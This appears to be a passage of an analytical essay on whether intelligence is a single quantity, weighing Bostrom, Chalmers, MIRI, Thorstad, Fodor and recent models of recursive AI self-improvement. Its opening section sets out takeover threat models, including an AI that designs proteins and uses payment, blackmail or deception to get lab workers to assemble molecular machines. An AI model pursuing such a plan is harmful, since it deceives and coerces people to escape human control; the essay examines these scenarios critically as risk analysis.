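Bostrom describes an AI with more than one of the six superpowers but not all of them, though he doesn't point out how uneven its abilities are. In this scenario, borrowed from Yudkowsky, an AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get somebody to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive system of molecular machines, which the AI uses to build better ones.

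Only the protein design and the molecular engineering require superhuman ability. Bostrom says that the other steps need no more than human intelligence, and that people talk gullible strangers into following simple instructions every day. A human also thought of the plan, so the scenario requires one superpower and ordinary competence at planning and persuasion. A system that could design the proteins but couldn't write a convincing email would fail at the third step unless a human accomplice wrote it.

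The scenario's structure is informative even if its chemistry is doubtful. Each route to control requires a minimum level of several abilities, and the minimums differ between routes. Suppose one plan needs at least 95 for research, 50 for persuasion and 50 for planning, while another needs 40, 95 and 80. System X scores (97, 55, 60) and could carry out the first plan. System Y scores (90, 90, 75) and could carry out neither. Y's average is 85 and X's is about 71, so someone who judged the risk by average score would worry more about Y, even though only X could carry out a plan.

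Some of the minimums may be well below the human level, and others may be far above the level of any individual, because people cooperate. The minimums can also change. If laboratories start checking every DNA order carefully, the plan will need more skill at deception. So we can't tell whether a system meets the minimums just from knowing whether it is better or worse than a human.

An AI may have some advantages in cooperation, too. On page 89, Bostrom describes a hundred conspirators, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the rest. Each of the sixty has to worry that thirty-five of them will then turn on the other twenty-five, and so on, which gives everyone a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single AI agent with one set of goals wouldn't have this problem. Test scores don't measure this advantage, but it may matter a good deal against opponents who disagree with one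 another. It would be smaller if the AI consisted of many agents that didn't trust each other.

### Dangerous systems with uneven abilities

Some writers think the larger danger comes from systems with only a few superhuman abilities. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, calls such a system a "savant". The term covers any software that greatly exceeds people in one or a few domains, from a pocket calculator to a program that predicts how proteins fold. He draws a savant as a chart with twenty spokes, two of which extend beyond a circle that marks human performance. In his chart of a superintelligence, all but three spokes extend beyond the circle.

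Sotos argues that intelligence does no harm until somebody connects it to something that can act on the world, such as a laboratory, a weapon or a means of communication. People already control many such things. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people could use savant software to design the microbe and then make it themselves. Such software has to come before a superintelligence, he says, because a superintelligence must by definition excel at biotechnology along with everything else.

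He supports this with a calculation. Suppose N people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. Then civilisation has an even chance of lasting

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance that one of them does so reaches 50% after 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more likely to end civilisation than one of the biologists shortens that period by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, it would shorten the period by less than seven hours.

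The small numbers come from treating the superintelligence as one more biologist, an assumption that people who worry about superintelligence reject. Sotos also considers a system with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation every year, which he says is equivalent to adding 50,000 people who are able to end it. He thinks a world with that many such people is nearer and more probable than software with the goal of killing us. But by the same formula, such a system would reduce the 231 years to about 13. So the importance of superintelligence depends on how likely it is to be hostile and how soon it might arrive, and the formula can't determine either.

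Sotos's argument shows that a system can be dangerous without being broadly superior to humans. In his cases, though, a person sets the goal, makes the plan and does the physical work, and the software does only the part that the person can't. This makes savants dangerous as tools, which is a reason to restrict access to certain software and to protect laboratories. It doesn't show that a savant would seize control by itself, and most of his savants, including the calculator, obviously couldn't.

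The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word "savant" more broadly. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, her savant systems include chatbots, which deal with many subjects and surpass us at some tasks but struggle with others that adults find very basic, such as counting. Schneider warns that we may be caught off guard if we expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove a lack of general ability, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. Such a system might have the ordinary competence that a takeover plan requires, along with one or two abilities far beyond ours, and still look too foolish to worry about.

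### Power rather than intelligence

Other critics accept that AI could be dangerous but think that intelligence is the wrong thing to study. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, and want to prevent those capabilities from turning into power and that power from turning into a loss of human control.

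Animals offer some evidence that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power. Bostrom begins chapter 6 by saying that we dominate the Earth mainly because our brains have a slightly expanded set of faculties, and he infers that anything far more intelligent than us could be extremely powerful. In a passage that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis objects that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to us as we stand to a mouse. Elephants also have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them, and Davis asks what would follow if a superintelligence stood to us as an elephant does to a mouse.

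Bostrom could answer that the last increase was special because it let people pass on knowledge from one generation to the next. He does say that our intelligence lets us transmit culture more efficiently. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asks why we should credit general intelligence at all, when better ways of storing and sharing information might explain our success. Another says that the capabilities of people 20,000 years ago were closer to those of chimpanzees than to ours. Someone else points out that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both observations can be true, in which case our power came partly from new abilities and partly from knowledge accumulated over a very long time. An AI system trained on human writing would start with much of that knowledge, so it might not get another jump of the same size by being cleverer.

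Bostrom's six superpowers are all ways of turning ability into power, so the argument about power doesn't refute him. The disagreement is over how easily ability becomes power. Bostrom says that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one compliant human helper would probably be enough to complete its secret preparations. Sotos replies that even a perfect plan may call for things that don't exist yet, such as seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, and that people could interfere while the system obtains them. Kelly makes a similar point against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that cells take days or years to show the result of an experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

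These delays help us only if somebody notices what the system is doing and can stop it. They also disappear if people hand over power willingly. Sotos gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who did not have a superintelligent brain but killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus. The same brain could not have done this in Switzerland. If a government put an AI system in charge of an apparatus like Stalin's, the system would not have to outwit humanity to gain that power.

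## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion need a single quantity?

Critics of the single axis are most persuasive when they object to the intelligence explosion, because an explosion requires something that grows. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will improve at an increasing rate should be able to say what is increasing and in what units.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

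Good's definition compares a machine with people one activity at a time and requires it to be far better at each, so it uses no overall scale. The rest of his argument relies on a single activity, designing machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, explains why machines would keep designing better machines. If people designed the first such machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than the best machine people can design. It can therefore design something better than itself, and so can its successor. "Better" has to include being better at designing machines, since a successor that improved only at something else, such as writing poetry, would end the series.

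So Good's argument needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, and it doesn't require a ranking of all minds. But he gives no reason why the improvements should stay large. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21 percent above the starting point. If each generation instead gained 10 percent, fifty generations would bring more than a hundredfold increase. A ranking of the machines would be the same in both cases, so we need some kind of quantity to distinguish an explosion from a series that levels off.

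### Bostrom's equation

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes an equation for that quantity:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

He uses "optimisation power" to mean the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. (Yudkowsky's measure in bits has the same name but is a different quantity.) Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. At first people supply the effort, but a capable enough machine can contribute too. If its contribution rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

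One of Bostrom's worked trajectories is much steeper. The philosopher David Thorstad describes it in a critique of such growth claims: according to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to reach a thousand times its starting level, and it heads towards infinity as month 18 approaches. We can reproduce these figures with the equation

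dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I)

where I is intelligence, starting at 1, and t is time in months. If we replaced (1 + I) with 1, intelligence would simply double every 18 months. The extra I makes the percentage growth rate rise along with intelligence, as it might if the machine did more and more of the work.

The infinity depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a second examiner scores the same machines with J = I/(1 + I). J rises whenever I rises, so both examiners rank the machines in the same order. But J starts at 0.5, is 0.67 when the first examiner reports a doubling, and is 0.999 when the first reports a thousandfold increase. It grows by a steady 3.9 percent a month and approaches 1 at 18 months. We would need to know what effect a unit of I has in the world to prefer the first examiner's graph. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom provides no units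 for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance.

Bostrom attaches several caveats, which MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* lists in his defence. He calls the single dimension a simplifying assumption and says the equations are "intended for illustration only". On page 76 he notes recalcitrance would not stay constant as a system approached the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". On page 77 he says he only wants to illustrate how feedback has a larger accelerating effect once AI systems do most of the work on AI.

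That last claim is modest and doesn't require a scale for all minds. But Bostrom also argues that a fast takeoff (minutes, hours or days) or a moderate one is highly likely. This forecast needs other support, because the equation is only an illustration.

### The exchange between Davis and MIRI

In his October 2014 review, Davis wrote that Bostrom, if asked, would certainly call the single dimension a simplifying assumption that makes the analysis concrete. Davis objected that the argument "depends rather strongly on this idealization". Without it, he argued, important parts become significantly weaker, including Bostrom's expectation that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Davis accepted that processing speed, memory and brain size are one-dimensional quantities, but said we don't know how they relate to intelligence.

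Davis is right that a caveat doesn't remove a premise. But he never writes out the argument without the idealisation, so his readers can't see which step fails.

MIRI published its reply in February 2015. Some of it concerns Davis's wording. For instance, MIRI objects that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite, although Davis had already added a footnote allowing for limits such as the finite size of the universe. The more important part is a version of the explosion argument from Chalmers (2010) that doesn't mention intelligence. Suppose we can create systems that program better than we do, and those systems can create still better programmers. Suppose also that programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities. Then, unless something prevents it, those reasoning abilities will explode too. MIRI finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's, and agrees with his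 endnote that the argument doesn't need a single dimension.

MIRI then replaces the question of how fast intelligence would grow with five others:

1. Will the first superintelligent AI probably come from systems that improve themselves?
2. If so, how much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that makes it easier to improve that same ability again?
3. Will improvements in this ability accelerate, or will they keep stalling?
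4. Will the other abilities we care about improve along with it, or lag far behind?
5. If everything does accelerate, will superintelligence take decades, months or hours to arrive?

The questions show that Bostrom can state his thesis without a single scale, as MIRI claims, but not that the thesis is equally likely without one. Davis had said that the argument is weaker without a single scale, and the fourth question raises a new way it could fail. That question arises only if there is more than one thing to improve.

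MIRI partly answers the fifth question by appealing to speed. Davis had remarked that running faster only saves time, and MIRI replies that saving time is the kind of ability Bostrom is worried about. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Speed is a measurable quantity, so this argument doesn't depend on how many dimensions intelligence has. But MIRI grants that research may have to wait for equipment however fast anyone thinks, as Kelly later argued about colliders.

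An older argument has the same strength and the same weakness. In 1996, as Chalmers recounts, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience it. Once the designers are themselves AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. It needs no scale of intelligence, but it does need chip factories to speed up as much as the chip designers. (Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.)

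Another reply to Davis, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps Bostrom's equation but treats intelligence as a list of numbers, each with its own recalcitrance. Optimisation power remains a single amount, which the author compares to money that can be spent on a problem. The author still expects a fast takeoff unless a bottleneck holds back all the abilities relevant to improving AI, but concedes that Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger with models with more than one dimension.

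### Chalmers's version

Chalmers was more open about the assumption than Bostrom was four years later. He says his main argument requires that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. For now, he assumes a measure that gives every system a value. He needs one because his definition of superintelligence compares distances. A superintelligent system must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

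The crucial step in this argument is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He admits that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough.

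He then drops the measure, in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". This version needs three things:

- a capacity G that amplifies itself, so that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G
- the ability to create systems that have more of G than we do
- a capacity H that we care about and that correlates with G, so that a large enough increase in G can always produce a certain small increase in H.

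G might be programming ability, while H might be the ability to do science or create weapons. Chalmers says that whether a given H correlates with G is a substantive question, and that a link with science looks more plausible than one with happiness. But he also points out that the correlation only needs to hold within one type of system that we can build, such as one family of designs, and not across all possible minds. That is a much weaker requirement than a general factor covering people, calculators and bats.

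G still has to be a quantity, since a ranking alone can't show whether two increases are proportionate. Chalmers has therefore replaced a single scale for all minds with a scale of programming ability, and a critic can ask whether programming also has many dimensions. MIRI suggests in a footnote that programming ability might divide into searching for suitable code and testing it. We can end this regress by measuring an effect instead of a skill. For example, people who disagree completely about intelligence can still agree on how many days a system takes to halve the cost of training its successor.

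There is little evidence for proportionality in either version. Chalmers gives the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose design capacity he says was only relatively slightly greater than an average human's, yet led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns will last. He also accuses Chalmers of switching from intelligence to design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

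If Chalmers used "design capacity" throughout his argument, it wouldn't be obvious, as Thorstad says, that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average person was small.

### A model with two abilities

A simple model shows what takes the place of the single axis. Let p be an AI system's ability at programming and s its ability at strategy, and suppose that the system does all the research on improving itself. The simplest equations are

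dp/dt = ap and ds/dt = bp

where a is a positive constant, and b is another constant that is positive or zero. The first equation means that the better the system programs, the faster its programming improves. The second means that it can also use its programming ability to improve its strategy. If b is above zero, both abilities grow exponentially in the long run. If b is zero, programming explodes and strategy stays flat.

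In that model, the system doesn't need strategy for its research. Suppose that it does, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. We can then replace the first equation with

dp/dt = a × min(p, s)

where min(p, s) is the smaller of the two abilities, in units chosen so that research needs them in equal amounts. If s is flat, p grows exponentially only until it passes s. After that, its growth is linear.

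In the table, p starts at 1 and s at 8. Programming doubles every year when nothing limits it. Where gains carry over, b is one-tenth of a.

| Does research need strategy? | Do gains carry over to strategy? | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | p = 1,024, s = 110 | p ≈ 1,000,000, s ≈ 105,000 |
| No | No | p = 1,024, s = 8 | p ≈ 1,000,000, s = 8 |
| Yes | No | p = 47, s = 8 | p = 102, s = 8 |
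| Yes | Yes | p = 80, s = 27 | p = 736, s = 233 |

If gains in programming don't carry over to strategy, the outcome depends on whether research needs strategy. If it doesn't, the AI becomes an extremely good programmer but gets no better at strategy. It might be dangerous as a hacker, but it wouldn't be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. If research does need strategy, there is no explosion in anything, and programming improves by about 5.5 points a year however good the AI gets at it.

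In the last row, strategy is also a bottleneck, yet both abilities end up growing exponentially, though they double only about every 3.2 years. A lagging ability slows the explosion but stops it only if gains in other abilities never improve the lagging one.

So the explosion argument doesn't need a single axis. It needs gains in the self-improving ability to carry over to the other abilities that matter, and it needs every ability that research depends on to be improvable. On a single axis both conditions hold automatically, because p and s are the same. Without a single axis, they are empirical claims that could be true of some AI systems and false of others. The argument therefore survives when the idealisation is loosened, as MIRI said, but it is weaker, as Davis said.

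The model leaves out a good deal, including any tendency for improvements to become harder to find.

### What might hold an explosion back

Benthall rejects the explosion without relying on a single scale either. He argues that we should study the particular tasks a system would need in order to improve itself, because we can define performance on those tasks much better than "intelligence". He chooses prediction, which contributes to several of Bostrom's superpowers, including hacking and social manipulation. He models it with Bayes' rule, in which a reasoner starts with some prior belief about each hypothesis and updates those beliefs on data. The quality of a prediction then depends on four things:

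- *Accuracy.* A system can calculate the update more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- *Speed.* It can find faster algorithms, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- *The prior.* It can't intelligently improve its starting beliefs without data, because the prior is by definition whatever it didn't learn from data.
- *Data.* There is no fixed limit, but the system has to go out and get the data from the world.

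Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, and that people worried about AI should look at who can access and store data. His analysis is a useful way to look for a variable like s in the two-ability model, and data is a plausible candidate. But a limit protects us only if it is close, and chess programs overtook Kasparov even though they can't do better than perfect play. A system could also buy hardware and collect data, and Benthall acknowledges that this would depend on its surroundings.

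Benthall also shows that a small change in assumptions alters the outcome of Bostrom's equation. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly, because a machine that is twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort against twice the difficulty. Bostrom's remark about physical limits on page 76 means Benthall isn't quite right to say that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance, but the remark does little to show how early the rise might begin.

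Thorstad argues that improvements become harder to find early on. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent quantity, and disputes only the claim that it would grow so fast for so long. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for it with far more labour and capital. Since Thorstad measures these cases in drugs, dollars and transistors, they count against an explosion whether or not intelligence has one dimension.

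Another of his arguments does depend on a scale. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in several tasks, including chess, Go and weather prediction, and he infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware. But chess ratings are roughly logarithmic in the odds of winning. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 45 points a year, roughly the pace that AI Impacts found for the best chess programs, multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.3 every year. Its odds rise exponentially while its rating rises linearly, so we can't determine from the chess data whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially.

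Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks what believers in an intelligence explosion mean by intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Someone who thinks that intelligence is proportional to hardware must say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks for a notion of intelligence that makes this true and also implies that such an increase would bring the powers that people fear.

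### Models of AI research in 2025 and 2026

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system can use cognitive work to develop faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more cognitive work, and he asked how much more. Cognitive work is still rather abstract, but economists have since modeled the same loop using quantities that AI companies could measure.

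The most detailed of these is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The main quantity that grows in its model is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability. If that computing power halves, A doubles. By one measure, training a system to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 now takes 1/700 of the computing power it took when GPT-2 appeared.

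Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in this loop with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. They say that progress is a self-sustaining acceleration if the percentage growth rate of A rises as A rises, while the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed. This happens when

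(effect of A on discoveries) + (effect of C on discoveries) × (effect of A on C) > 1

where C stands for the capabilities of AI systems and "discoveries" means the rate at which A improves. The first term covers the ways in which past discoveries help or hinder new ones directly. Suppose it is 0.4. If a 1 percent rise in A raises C by 2 percent, and a 1 percent rise in C raises discoveries by 0.4 percent, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and progress accelerates.

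The model represents capability as a single number, C, but the condition doesn't depend on the scale chosen for C, as Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote. If we squared every system's capability score, a 1 percent rise in A would raise the new score by 4 percent instead of 2, and a 1 percent rise in the new score would raise discoveries by 0.2 percent instead of 0.4. The product is 0.8 either way. C only links algorithms to discoveries, and somebody who could measure the effect of algorithms on discoveries directly wouldn't need a capability score.

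This holds only for the acceleration of A. Whether capabilities themselves are accelerating depends on how we score them, as with Bostrom's I and J.

In another version, Cunningham and colleagues split C into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the loop, so algorithmic efficiency could take off without a similar acceleration in the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably show up in work that computers can easily check, such as software and mathematics, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. This resembles the row of the table in which programming explodes and strategy doesn't, though they allow that narrow progress might later spill over.

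The loop can also stall if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose that training a system takes two processes whose compute requirements add up, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and that AI can improve only the second. If A₁ stays at 1 while A₂ rises from 1 to 100, overall efficiency rises from 0.5 to 0.99. A hundredfold improvement in one process doesn't quite double the total, and further improvement can never bring it to 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the unimproved process uses most of the compute. Thorstad makes the same point about an algorithm that can never run more than ten times as fast, because a tenth of its work can't be sped up.

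Computing power may be a bottleneck as well. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which C = min(A, T) × T, where T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, capabilities rise with A until A reaches 10, and then stay at 100 however much the algorithms improve. They consider this case because Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5 times a year for the largest systems and about 1.5 times for small ones. On those figures, even algorithmic efficiency isn't quite a single quantity, since its rate of progress depends on the size of the system.

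The most detailed version of the model has five quantities that accumulate: algorithmic efficiency, data, and three separate stocks of computing power, used for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Each can help the others grow, partly because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Whether the system accelerates depends on a single number, the largest eigenvalue of the table of elasticities that links the five. That number measures how strong the feedback is, not how intelligent any system is.

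### Is the loop strong enough yet?

For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues return to a simpler model and use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity benefit. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point.

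That is below the threshold, although the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The single index matters more in this estimate than in the theory. The 15 percent threshold relies on data about how the index rises with computing power, and the 9 percent comes from what engineers say about their work. Comparing the two assumes that a point on the index means the same thing in both cases. The loop is weaker than the comparison suggests if additional computing power mostly improves abilities that researchers don't need, and stronger if it mostly improves the ones they do.

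Other measurements track one part of research at a time instead of using an index. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August.

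Output, success at making decisions, and spending are all growing here. More code doesn't always mean more progress, and spending shows how much researchers use AI rather than how good it is. The result on research decisions is the most relevant to whether gains carry over, because judgement about what to try is a leading candidate for the ability that lags. That judgement has improved, but we can't tell from these units whether it is keeping up with coding.

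In July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note in which two of the paper's authors list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out (METR, 2026). The reasons include shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI systems will gain abilities useful only for AI research. The two authors don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

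## Do the arguments switch between different meanings of intelligence?

An AI system that surpassed people at nearly everything would be much less worrying if it wanted only what we want. Writers who warn about AI therefore also claim that a highly intelligent machine could want almost anything. Some critics reply that "intelligence" means something different in this claim than it did earlier in the argument. If an early step is true only of one kind of intelligence and a later step only of another, the conclusion doesn't follow, whether or not either kind has a single dimension.

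### Three meanings in Bostrom's book

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On page 22, it is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. On pages 70 and 76, it is a quantity measurable along one dimension. On page 107, it is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out how to get what you want). Fodor judges how plausible four steps of Bostrom's argument would be under each meaning.

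| Meaning of "intelligence" | A fast takeoff | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | No change to those goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of human cognitive abilities | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| One measurable quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

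No single meaning makes all four steps likely. Fodor considers this fatal to the argument, although he admits that his ratings are vague and subjective.

Bostrom says that a superintelligence would be better than people at improving AI, because improving AI is one of the cognitive tasks that people perform. Fodor points out that this argument relies on the meaning from page 22, while the equation for exponential growth needs a single quantity. He is right about the equation, but his rating of "highly unlikely" is harder to accept, because several abilities can grow together, as programming and strategy do in the two-ability model when gains carry over. A commenter on the essay calls the single quantity "a red herring" for a similar reason.

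Fodor also doubts that skill at planning would give a system all six of Bostrom's superpowers, since scientific research and social manipulation require much more. Fodor is right if planning is one ability among many. But Bostrom's phrase ends with "in general", and someone who can't predict how people will react to an insult isn't good at prediction in general. On this broader reading, a system has a lot of means-ends intelligence only if it can achieve its goals in many kinds of situations, so it must have whatever knowledge of science and people those situations require. Legg and Hutter's informal definition is equally broad. The superpowers then follow almost by definition, and the hard question is whether anyone will build such a system.

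The objection is more serious for goals. Bostrom's standard example of an absurd goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. But human abilities include pondering moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and criticising one's own desires. Fodor finds it "extraordinarily unlikely" that an agent proficient at all of these would remain convinced that only paperclips were worth pursuing. The commenter replies that many people in history have combined a talent for moral philosophy with terrible desires.

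### The orthogonality thesis

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom named the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis. He writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so you can't infer a point's position on one from its position on the other. Bostrom explains that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else.

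Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for very complicated goals, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, the skill at means-ends reasoning that Fodor found on page 107. He illustrates it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be superb at getting what he does care about, and would then be highly intelligent in this sense.

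In Bostrom's 2014 book, the thesis no longer mentions axes. It states only that intelligence and final goals "are orthogonal", as quoted in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). But the surrounding text still describes "two axes spanning a graph", according to *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014).

We can remove the axis from the orthogonality thesis by replacing "level of intelligence" with "ability profile". The thesis then becomes that more or less any ability profile could go with more or less any final goal. We can no longer draw the graph, but the paperclip example still works. The risk argument requires even less, only that some ability profile would let a system take control and that a system with that profile could have goals that conflict with ours.

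The assumption of a single axis matters more if "orthogonal" means "uncorrelated", as it often does in statistics. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the weak claim that intelligent machines could have bad goals, then rely on the stronger claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. To test the stronger claim, we would have to rank systems by intelligence and check whether those near the top had better goals, or else test one ability at a time. The weak claim also leaves open how likely bad goals are, and a possible outcome can be too unlikely to plan for.

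A profile that includes moral reflection conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis only if the score for moral reflection depends on the system's goals. Suppose we score a system on the quality of its ethical arguments and on how well it predicts what thoughtful people would condemn. A skilled con artist might do well on both, so a high score seems compatible with almost any goal. But if we also score the system on whether it acts on the right answer, a high score rules out bad goals by definition, and the thesis is false of any profile that includes such a score. Bostrom therefore has to restrict the thesis to abilities that we can measure without checking the system's final goals. This barely weakens his argument, because planning, persuasion and hacking can all be measured this way.

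### Efficiency instead of intelligence

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, thinks the word "intelligence" has too many connotations. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he says "efficiency" would be a better term for the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the usual vocabulary but asks readers to take "superintelligence" to mean "superefficient algorithm".

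Armstrong defines superhuman AI task by task, as AI that would do better than the best human at all or almost all tasks. Even a human-level system would have to compose ironic limericks and debate the proper role of religion in politics as well as an average person. This meaning is about as broad as the one Fodor found on page 22. Armstrong keeps this broad meaning when he argues that such a system could have almost any goal, so the charge of equivocation doesn't apply to him.

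Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is false taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that describing them would take five planets' worth of material. He then defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. This claim doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, because "highly intelligent" can describe an agent that scores high on every ability.

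One of his arguments starts with an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose an oracle is connected to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI describes various plans, asks the oracle how many paperclips each would produce, and carries out the best one. Together they form a superintelligent system that pursues paperclips. Anyone who thinks such a system is impossible must also think an oracle is impossible to build, which is hard to believe because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions.

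Armstrong also rewords the opposing view. "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible to him, but "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. The comparison shows that words like "rational" suggest wisdom as well as skill. It doesn't show which sentence is true of a system that can debate ethics, and a critic could say that the word "algorithm" makes us forget that the system has this ability. Armstrong says that his arguments don't prove the thesis for the systems we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

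### A Go program that thinks outside the game

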